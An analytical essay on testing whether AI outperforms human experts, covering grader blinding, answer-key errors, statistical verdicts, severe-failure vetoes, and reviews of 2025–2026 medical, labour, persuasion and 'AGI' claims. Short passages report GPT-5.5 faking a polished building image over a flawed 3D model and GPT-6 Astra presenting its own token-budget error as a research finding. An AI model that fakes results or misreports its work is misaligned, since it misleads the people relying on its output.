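People slightly preferred GPT-4's versions when the texts were unlabeled, but not when they were correctly labeled. Swapping the correct labels shifted preferences by 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for the 13 AI judges, so blinding is more important when AI graders replace human ones. The experiment concerned literary style, where graders have little besides the label to base a judgment on, and the effect may be smaller for a tax calculation.

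Removing names may not be enough to hide which answers came from the AI. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), competing answers were given the same appearance, but the researchers still made the version with citations a secondary comparison because a product's choice and style of sources could identify it. Blinding can work with experts, though. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which spine surgeons couldn't tell AI-written application statements from human ones, and another in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts. After scoring, a tester can ask graders to guess who wrote each answer and check whether those who guessed correctly scored the AI differently.

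Graders also differ in how strict they are. In the audiology test, two of four blinded raters scored each consultation. The AI's average lead was 1.35 points on a five-point scale, but it ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 across individual raters. Leaving out each rater in turn gave leads of 1.10 to 1.60. The rater who gave the AI its largest lead scored only Chinese consultations, and without that rater the AI's lead on those consultations fell from 1.75 to about 1.3.

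It is safest for the same grader to score both the AI's and the expert's answers to each task, so that the grader's strictness affects both. The analysis should also treat the graders as a sample of possible graders. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for differences between graders raises p-values, and that collecting more ratings per item is an efficient way to offset the increase.

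A grading rubric can favour one side even when the graders are blinded. Li and colleagues used the same 21-item rubric to improve the AI's instructions and to score the final consultations, and they acknowledge that blinding doesn't solve this problem. One of the AI's 19 rules corresponds to a rubric item on checking that the patient has understood. Another forbids urgent escalation of a new or sudden symptom if a specialist has already assessed it, with no exception for new warning signs. The AI scored very well with that rule, although Li and colleagues write that clinicians would have to revise it before anyone used the system with patients. A tester can reduce the problem by having people outside the project write the grading criteria and by withholding the criteria from the developers until the system is final.

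### Answer keys that limit the lead

When experts write the answer key, an AI loses marks wherever it is right and the key is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. Experts get 80 of the other 90 right and give the key's wrong answer on eight of the faulty 10, so they score 88. They answer the remaining two faulty questions correctly, which makes their true score 82. An AI that answers all 100 correctly scores only 90, so its measured lead is two points when its true lead is 18.

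*TamilEOT* (2026) estimates such a limit for a test in which systems judge whether a speaker on the telephone has finished talking. Its labels are about 97.1% accurate, so a score well above that would mean the system was reproducing the labellers' mistakes. The best model scored 86.13%, so the limit hardly matters for this test yet.

Flawed test problems do matter in programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model often failed. Software engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Many of the automatic tests rejected correct solutions, in one case because the program lacked a function whose name the instructions never mentioned. A system that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best published score at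 the time was 80.9%.

Scores above such a limit can mean that the answers have leaked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could recite the original solution or exact problem details for some tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after finding that roughly 30% of its tasks were flawed too.

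Correcting an answer key may change a comparison with people more than a ranking of models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across the whole benchmark. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose while their rankings stayed similar. But a human baseline marked with the old key can't be compared with the new AI scores, so the tester has to mark the experts' answers again.

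Accurate answer keys may not exist for work beyond the best experts. Manheim gives the example of chess in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. Grandmasters could once have graded a program's moves, but by the late 1990s the moves they preferred weren't always the ones that won. Games between chess programs can show which moves win. No such contest exists for a program that finds a cancer no radiologist can see, and an answer key written by radiologists would count the finding as a false alarm.

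Where possible, the tester should mark answers against what happened later, such as whether a patient was diagnosed with cancer within three years, or run proofs through a proof checker. Otherwise, new experts can review each answer that disagrees with the answer key, without knowing which answer came from the key. They should review the human experts' disagreements as well as the AI's, plus a sample of answers that match the key, or the corrections will favour the AI. Even then, the reviewers may reject a treatment that is better than any they know.

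### An invented test in five domains

Suppose a tester gives 1,000 tasks per domain to a model with a plain interface, the same model in a harness, a group of individual experts, and teams of experts. The percentages of tasks done correctly are:

| Domain | Weight | Model alone | Model in harness | Median expert | Expert team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 20% | 82 | 90 | 75 | 84 |
| Law | 15% | 78 | 81 | 76 | 83 |
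| Medicine | 30% | 84 | 86 | 80 | 88 |
| Mathematics | 5% | 95 | 97 | 60 | 85 |
| Design | 30% | 55 | 62 | 78 | 85 |

Two systems, two comparators and four aggregation rules give 16 verdicts. With a superiority margin of zero, and taking the scores as exact, they are:

| Rule | Model alone v. median expert | Harness v. median expert | Model alone v. team | Harness v. team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every domain | No (leads in 4) | No (leads in 4) | No (leads in 1) | No (leads in 2) |
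| Majority | **Yes** (leads in 4) | **Yes** (leads in 4) | No (leads in 1) | No (leads in 2) |
| Equal average | **Yes** (+5.0) | **Yes** (+9.4) | No (−6.2) | No (−1.8) |
| Weighted average | No (−2.2) | **Yes** (+2.6) | No (−10.8) | No (−6.0) |

Five of the 16 verdicts favour the AI, all against the median expert. The harness changes only one verdict. The averages, weighted by the second column, are 76.8 for the median expert, 74.6 for the model alone, and 79.4 for the model in the harness. The model's poor score in design, which has almost a third of the weight, outweighs its 35-point lead in mathematics, which has a twentieth.

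Some of these verdicts could be due to luck. Assume for now that the only luck is in the choice of tasks and that the two sides' results are uncorrelated. The model's results against the median expert are then:

| Domain | Lead | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +35 | 1.7 | Below 0.00001 |
| Software | +7 | 1.8 | 0.00007 |
| Medicine | +4 | 1.7 | 0.0099 |
| Law | +2 | 1.9 | 0.14 |
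| Design | −23 | 2.0 | Above 0.99 |

A majority is three of five, so the tester multiplies the third smallest p-value by three, which gives 3 × 0.0099, or about 0.03. The claim that the model wins a majority therefore passes at the 5% level but fails at 2.5%. Fisher's version gives 0.04, which also passes at 5% and fails at 2.5%, so the verdict depends on the level set in the plan.

At 2.5%, four of the 16 verdicts are "confirmed", two are "not shown" and ten are "refuted". The confirmed claims are the model's equal average and all three of the harness's wins over the median expert. The model's majority win is one of the two not shown.

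The other is the claim that the harness beats the expert team in most domains. It fails on the scores alone, because the harness leads in only two. But the harness trails by just two points in both law and medicine, and either deficit could be luck. To refute the claim, the tester would have to apply the same test in the opposite direction and show that there are at least three domains where the harness isn't ahead. Its deficit in design is clear, but the third smallest p-value is 0.12, and multiplying by three gives 0.37, which is too high to refute the claim.

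Allowing for chance in which experts were sampled further weakens the evidence for the model. If each median comes from 40 people whose skills have a standard deviation of eight points, the standard error in medicine rises from 1.7 to 2.3 and the p-value rises to 0.043. Multiplied by three, that p-value becomes 0.13, so the majority win no longer passes even at the 5% level, though the four confirmed verdicts still hold.

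Requiring a superiority margin removes most of those confirmations. If outperforming means leading by more than five points, only the harness's equal average, which is 9.4 points ahead, is still confirmed. The harness's majority win and the model's equal average change to "not shown". The claim based on the harness's weighted average is refuted because that lead is only 2.6 points.

### Who has to prove that the AI is safe

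Suppose also that, on 1,000 medical tasks each, the model alone had eight severe failures, the harness had ten and the experts had four. Under the claim's veto rule, the AI's severe failure rate must not be higher than the experts'.

The AI's counts of severe failures are at least twice the experts', but the numbers are small. If the model and the experts had the same true rate, each of their 12 severe failures would be equally likely to come from either. The chance that eight or more would come from the model is 19%. For the harness, the chance of ten or more out of 14 is 9%. Neither difference is significant at the 5% level, so these results don't show that the AI is more dangerous.

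With the same data, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. If critics have it, the veto doesn't apply, and the harness keeps its three wins over the median expert. If the claimant has to show that the AI's failure rate is no higher, all three claims fail, because ten failures against four don't support that conclusion.

A bigger test could settle the matter. If the true rates are eight and four per 1,000, showing the difference with 80% power takes about 5,800 tasks per side. A claimant who wants to show that the AI's rate is no more than two per 1,000 higher needs about 15,700 tasks per side, even if both true rates are four per 1,000.

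A small test helps whoever doesn't have the burden of proof. When a developer pays for the test and decides its size, putting the burden on critics rewards the developer for running a test too small to detect harm. Anyone whose claim would justify replacing doctors with AI should therefore have to prove that the AI is safe. A critic who says that AI has been shown to be more dangerous than doctors should have to prove that too, and these figures don't establish it either.

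The plan also has to say whether a veto cancels the whole claim or only the win in that field. If it cancels the whole claim, the harness fails. If it cancels only the win in medicine, the harness still leads the median expert in software, law and mathematics. The third smallest p-value is then 0.0032, for law. Three times that is about 0.01, so the majority claim passes.

### A completed specification

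The last version of the template claim covers 20 domains, with 2,000 tasks and 200 practitioners in each. Each practitioner does ten tasks, which is too few to measure one person well, so the claim compares the AI with the average practitioner instead of the median one. Using the average also avoids the need for a justification that McCaslin and colleagues require when the human figure is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's.

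If practitioners average 80%, with a standard deviation of eight points in skill, and the AI scores 90% in every domain, the AI has about a 98% chance of passing the test for 16 domains, before allowing for differences between graders. If the AI leads by ten points in exactly 16 domains and by less than five in the others, its chance is about 27%, because all 16 have to produce a clear result.

The practitioners would need up to 80,000 hours. Week-long tasks would take far longer, so the claim is limited to work an expert can finish in two hours.

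| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | On tasks of up to two hours, model M in harness H outperforms the average licensed practitioner by more than five percentage points in at least 16 of 20 domains, with no more than one severe failure per 1,000 tasks. |
| System | Model M, version of 1 October, at high reasoning effort, in version 2.3 of harness H, with web search but no code execution. It gets the same prompt in every domain, one attempt per task, two hours and $50. Nobody helps it after the task text. |
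| Comparator | In each domain, 200 practitioners drawn at random from those licensed for at least five years. Each works alone, under supervision, on ten tasks from their own specialty, with web search and their usual software but no generative AI. They receive their normal fee and a bonus for accuracy. |
| Domains | The tester draws 20 at random from a national list of occupations, leaving out mainly physical ones, and publishes the list before testing. Nobody may split, merge or drop a domain afterwards. |
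| Tasks | 2,000 new, unpublished tasks per domain. The AI and one practitioner attempt each task. |
| Grading | Two specialists score both answers to a task without knowing who wrote them, using criteria the developer hasn't seen. A third settles disagreements. New specialists review answers that conflict with the key, from both sides, and a sample of those that match it. |
| Severe failures | Any act or omission that, if nobody intervened, would probably kill or permanently injure someone or cost them more than $1 million, including people outside the task. Three specialists decide by majority vote, without knowing the source. |
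| Statistics | The tester calculates a one-sided p-value in each domain for a lead above five points, allowing for variation between tasks, practitioners and graders, then multiplies the 16th smallest by five. |
| Confirmed | The result is no more than 0.025, and the AI has at most 29 severe failures in its 40,000 attempts, which puts its rate below one per 1,000 with 95% confidence. |
| Refuted | The reverse test shows at the same level that the lead is five points or less in at least five domains, or the AI has 52 or more severe failures. |
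| Not shown | Any other result. The claimant has the burden of proof, so nobody may cite the test as evidence that the claim is true or that it is false. |
| Publication | The tester reports every domain's lead and interval, all severe failures by cause, and the numbers of practitioners who declined or dropped out, whatever the verdict. |

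## Checking claims made in 2025 and 2026

Medicine is a good place to start because its researchers have repeatedly given AI systems and experts the same work. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a July 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, includes a table of eight studies that compare AI with physicians. AI outperformed physicians on every measure in the table, by 8 to 55 percentage points.

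### Eight comparisons with doctors

The eight wins out of eight count as only one domain, or perhaps two, toward a claim of broad superiority, because all the studies concern diagnosing patients or deciding what to do next. None covers surgery or nursing. The studies tested several different systems, from GPT-4 to a specially trained version of Google's PaLM 2, so no single system has beaten doctors in all of them. These models are far behind the current ones, so the results may understate what AI can do now.

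The test conditions often suited a language model better than a doctor. Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials, one with six written case summaries and one with five. In three studies of Google's models, actors playing patients described their symptoms by text chat, so the doctors couldn't examine them or hear their voices. McDuff and colleagues used published cases that contain enough clues to reach the diagnosis, whereas a new patient's notes may not.

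Three of the studies included a group of doctors who could use the AI, and the AI alone still scored higher than they did. In the first trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In their second, doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, practically a tie. In the study by McDuff and colleagues, AI help raised the doctors' score from 44.4% to 51.7%, while the AI alone scored 59.1%.

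None of these figures measures how often severe failures occur. The computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that current medical benchmarks can't measure clinical ability at all. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, they say the tests miss the complexity of real cases and leave out what nurses and other staff know.

### Emergency patients in Boston

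Brodeur and colleagues answered part of that objection in a study published in Science on 30 April 2026, one of the eight in the table. They ran six experiments with OpenAI's o1 and more than 100 physicians. In one, o1 suggested diagnoses for 143 published cases. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that o1 put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and included it somewhere on its list in 78.3%. Counting near misses raised the figure to 97.9%. The AI's score can differ by 46 points depending on the marking rule, so any comparison with doctors must use the same rule for both.

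The AI's largest lead was in decisions about managing patients, where it scored 89% and the physicians 34%. In diagnostic reasoning, it scored 97% to their 74%. The first trial by Goh and colleagues also reported 74%. If that figure comes from the same doctors, the two wins aren't independent evidence.

In another experiment, described by Smithsonian Magazine, researchers gave the written records of 76 real emergency patients at three stages of care to two doctors and a preview version of o1. At triage, the first stage, the AI gave the exact diagnosis or a close one for 51 patients (67.1%), against 42 (55.3%) for the human comparison.

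A lead of nine patients could be luck. Miller's formula for two separate samples gives a standard error of 7.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 11.8-point lead runs from about −4 to 27. Both sides saw the same patients, which should narrow the interval. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, it would run from about 1 to 23. The AI would then be ahead, but a lead of more than five points would still be "not shown". Neither calculation allows for the choice of doctors, and two doctors are too few to show much about how doctors vary.

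The headline of Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) is half right. The test used real, untidy records, which made it harder than one with neat summaries. But the hospital had already treated the patients, nobody acted on the AI's answers, and neither the AI nor the doctors could look at a scan or ask the patient a question. In the accuracy figures, a missed heart attack also counts the same as a missed harmless rash.

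The researchers differed in how much they claimed. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Adam Rodman, a senior author, said the study definitively shows that reasoning models can meet the criteria for diagnosis at the highest levels of human performance. The emergency experiment can't support that, because the better of two randomly chosen doctors stands on average at only the 67th percentile of the profession. Peter Brodeur told DHI, a digital health publication, that "in no way are we advocating that AI is ready to replace physicians". He wants trials that follow new patients and examine how doctors and AI work together, which is the right next step.

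### Microsoft's virtual panel

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its Diagnostic Orchestrator correctly diagnosed difficult cases more than four times as often as experienced physicians. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes a test built from 304 cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. The AI or the doctor starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a virtual price, before naming a diagnosis. The orchestrator scored 85.5% with OpenAI's o3. Twenty-one physicians from the US and UK, with 5 to 20 years of experience, averaged 20% on the cases they completed.

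The system tested was a language model plus an orchestrator, which makes the model act as a panel of doctors who propose questions, check costs and review the reasoning. The orchestrator improved every model Microsoft tried, and 85.5% is the result of the best combination, so the claim doesn't apply to o3 in an ordinary chat window.

The physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI, which King and Nori say was meant to allow a fair comparison with "raw human performance". But the AI was organised as a panel, so its performance wasn't raw either. In real life, the cases often took several specialists to solve, and King and Nori write that no single physician could cover the whole series. A kidney specialist who can't diagnose a rare skin disease would normally ask a dermatologist.

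Doctors did solve most of these cases in some sense, since the answer key is the diagnosis published in the journal. The treating teams, with all the time and specialists they needed, would score close to 100%. That baseline is too generous because a journal is likely to prefer cases that end with an answer, but 20% is too low for a claim about medical practice. A better comparison would be a small team with the relevant specialist and its usual reference works, though nobody knows where between 20% and 100% it would score.

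A 65-point lead is far too large to explain by luck in the choice of cases, so the results support the claim that the orchestrator beats unaided individual doctors at rare, difficult diagnoses. It also spent less on tests. King and Nori acknowledge that they still have to test it on everyday illnesses, where a system that excels at rare diseases might suggest them too often. They report no rate of severe failures.

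### GDPval and freelance work

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, comes closer than a medical test to measuring the charter's "economically valuable work". Experts in an occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's and judge which is better. This pairwise grading suits reports and designs that have no single correct answer.

Readers need to check how a test that compares AI's work with professionals' work counts ties. Suppose graders prefer the AI's work in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer the professional's in 40 and call the other 20 ties. The AI "wins or ties" 60% of the time, and so does the professional. The claim that the AI "outperforms" professionals requires more wins than losses, by a margin set in advance.

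OpenAI's latest result compares two of its own models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer projects in consulting, finance and design, while producing 22% fewer tokens. This is good evidence of progress between versions, but without a comparison with human experts, it doesn't show whether either version is better than a consultant. Outsiders also can't rerun the test because it is internal.

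The choice of occupations is also in dispute. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing domains by their share of the economy. Their 206-task benchmark covers 11 domains where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and they chose to leave out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the best models, but using it to test a claim about "most" work would be circular, because it favours fields where AI is already useful. An overall rank can also hide a weakness in one domain, as when GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx despite doing badly at software engineering.

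The Remote Labor Index provides evidence against the claims in the launch announcements. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. People judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began.

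Even allowing for chance, 15.8% of 240 projects is far below half, so Fable 5 didn't match professionals at most of this work, let alone outperform them. The result is weaker evidence about newer models, because the rate was rising fast. It is also little evidence about how AI compares with lawyers or accountants, because many of the projects involve drawings, 3D models or video.

The researchers also tried replacing the human judges with AI ones. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the AI judge ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice. AI grading of such work would therefore be very weak evidence that AI outperforms experts.

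Some professional tests do penalize serious errors. IBTimes UK describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, on which any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. The same veto rule, applied to each task, would work just as well in a comparison with lawyers.

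### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do the jobs of its own staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so the index doesn't reflect their 17-point difference on Epoch AI's own work.

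In an earlier round in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They marked each piece of work against a list of requirements, and only a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements.

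Some failures were serious by a researcher's standards. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. An employer who trusted the write-up would have published a false result.

"No model passed any task" can still understate the models' ability, because passing requires meeting every requirement. If a task has 20 requirements and an AI has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time (0.82²⁰). Even at 95% per requirement, it would pass only about 36% of such tasks. Real requirements aren't independent, but a system can get much closer to professional quality while its pass rate stays near zero.

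Hong and colleagues had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing such tasks is reasonable for an organisation that wants to know what AI can't yet do. But the remaining tasks are then partly selected for AI's failure at them, so AI passing none of them isn't evidence that it can do none of Epoch AI's work.

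The employee standard is a threshold rather than a measure of how employees perform, and managers send back first drafts by good employees too. If staff drafts, graded blind on the same lists, met 95% of the requirements, Fable 5.2 would be 13 points behind, but if they met 80%, it would be level. Hong found that two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre, so the verdict on that task depends on whether the models are compared with an employee or a contractor.

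These results support the claim that in November 2026 a research organisation couldn't yet hand over a set of its harder tasks to AI without supervision. They don't refute a claim that AI outperforms the average professional at most office work, because Epoch AI's tasks come from one small employer and don't represent most occupations.

### Persuading people in writing

The strongest evidence that AI beats elite human performers at a common professional skill comes from persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, these participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI.

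They also made an unusual effort to recruit strong opponents. Besides ordinary online workers, they recruited roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation.

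| AI compared with | AI's lead in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Canvassers | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The AI's lead over the debaters would pass a test with a three-point margin but not one with a five-point margin. Weak debaters pulling down the average don't explain the lead, because even the best of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual persuaders, which was for a debater, was four points below the AI's average.

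Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back and let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

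The AI is more persuasive than champion debaters in realistic use, but its advantage comes from speed rather than from arguing better word for word. That speed is useful to a campaign deciding whom to put on its chat line, though a debater might call it unfair. Debaters and canvassers usually persuade by speaking, and these results don't show who would be more persuasive in a debate hall or on a doorstep.

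The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The ratio of "more than 3x" is much less certain than the AI's lead of 14.7 pence, because it is calculated by dividing by the canvassers' effect, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

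Most of the change in opinion faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI ahead by 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

A falsehood that changes someone's mind counts as a success in this test. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Testing whether AI is the better advocate, rather than the more effective one, would require the same limit on false statements for people and AI.

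### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He left users to decide for themselves. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

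To meet OpenAI's charter definition, Astra would have to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* don't test that, because they compare Astra with other AI models, on tasks from spreadsheets to hacking. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 50.0% on internal design tasks. Without professionals' scores on the same tasks, readers can't tell whether Astra did better or worse than a person would. The tables don't include GDPval.

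The announcement's only explicit comparison with people is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The games aren't paid work, and the human players weren't experts. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

The system tested also varies from row to row. OpenAI reports the best score at any reasoning setting, from a research environment that may differ slightly from the product. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. OpenAI addresses this in footnotes for two tests, saying that its ARC-AGI-3 settings don't specifically target the benchmark and that it didn't optimise the extra instructions it gave Astra on a coding test. On reverse engineering, OpenAI gives readers the information they need by publishing both the single-attempt score of 88.0% and the score of 99.2% within four attempts.

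Even against other models, Astra's lead depended on the domain. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but such a failure would refute only a claim about every task. The charter requires "most" work, so a system could meet it while failing at many things children find easy. Rebecca Johnson's objection that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by is harder to answer. OpenAI could have addressed it by choosing a list of occupations, a comparator and a margin before the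 launch.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while saying AGI was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed that it was a marketing term but thought it still mattered to a company raising money. Whatever the motive for the charter claim, the verdict is "not shown". Astra fell short of the standard on every task in Epoch AI's October test, but 11 tasks from one employer can't refute a claim about most paid work either.

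Claims about newer models have been more careful. The newsletter thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". This compares the model with the best humans, but one or two well-chosen fields would be enough to prove it. It leaves open how the model performs in other fields.

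In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick proposed a broader standard, that an AI can match the majority of human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on a computer. He judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there after asking it to make a video, turn a small keyboard into a games console and plan a business. His definition makes clear who and what to compare, but his evidence is one experienced user's opinion of a handful of projects that no experts attempted for comparison. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for settling the question.

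| Claim | System tested | Comparator | Breadth | Severe failures | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI diagnoses emergency patients better than doctors (Brodeur and colleagues) | Preview version of o1 | Two doctors, working from written records | Diagnosis of 76 patients | No separate rate | AI probably ahead at triage; a lead above five points not shown |
| AI is over four times as accurate as physicians (King and Nori) | Orchestrator with o3 | 21 doctors without colleagues, textbooks or AI | Rare, difficult diagnoses | No separate rate | A large lead over unaided individuals; no test against teams |
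| GPT-6.2 Astra improves on professional work (GDPval v2) | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Consulting, finance and design projects | No rate in the reported results | Progress between versions, not a lead over professionals |
| No model meets Epoch AI's staff standard (Hong) | Six models | A required standard, not measured staff scores | Tasks from one employer, with an easy one removed | Not counted separately | Models can't take over these tasks unsupervised |
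| AI out-persuades experts (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Several leading models | Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners | Text conversations with strangers | False claims measured, but no limit set | Confirmed in this domain, with a margin of up to three points over debaters |
| The "AGI era" has begun, by OpenAI's charter | GPT-6 Astra at its best settings | Mostly other AI models | Many benchmarks, few with human scores | No limit in the charter | Not shown |
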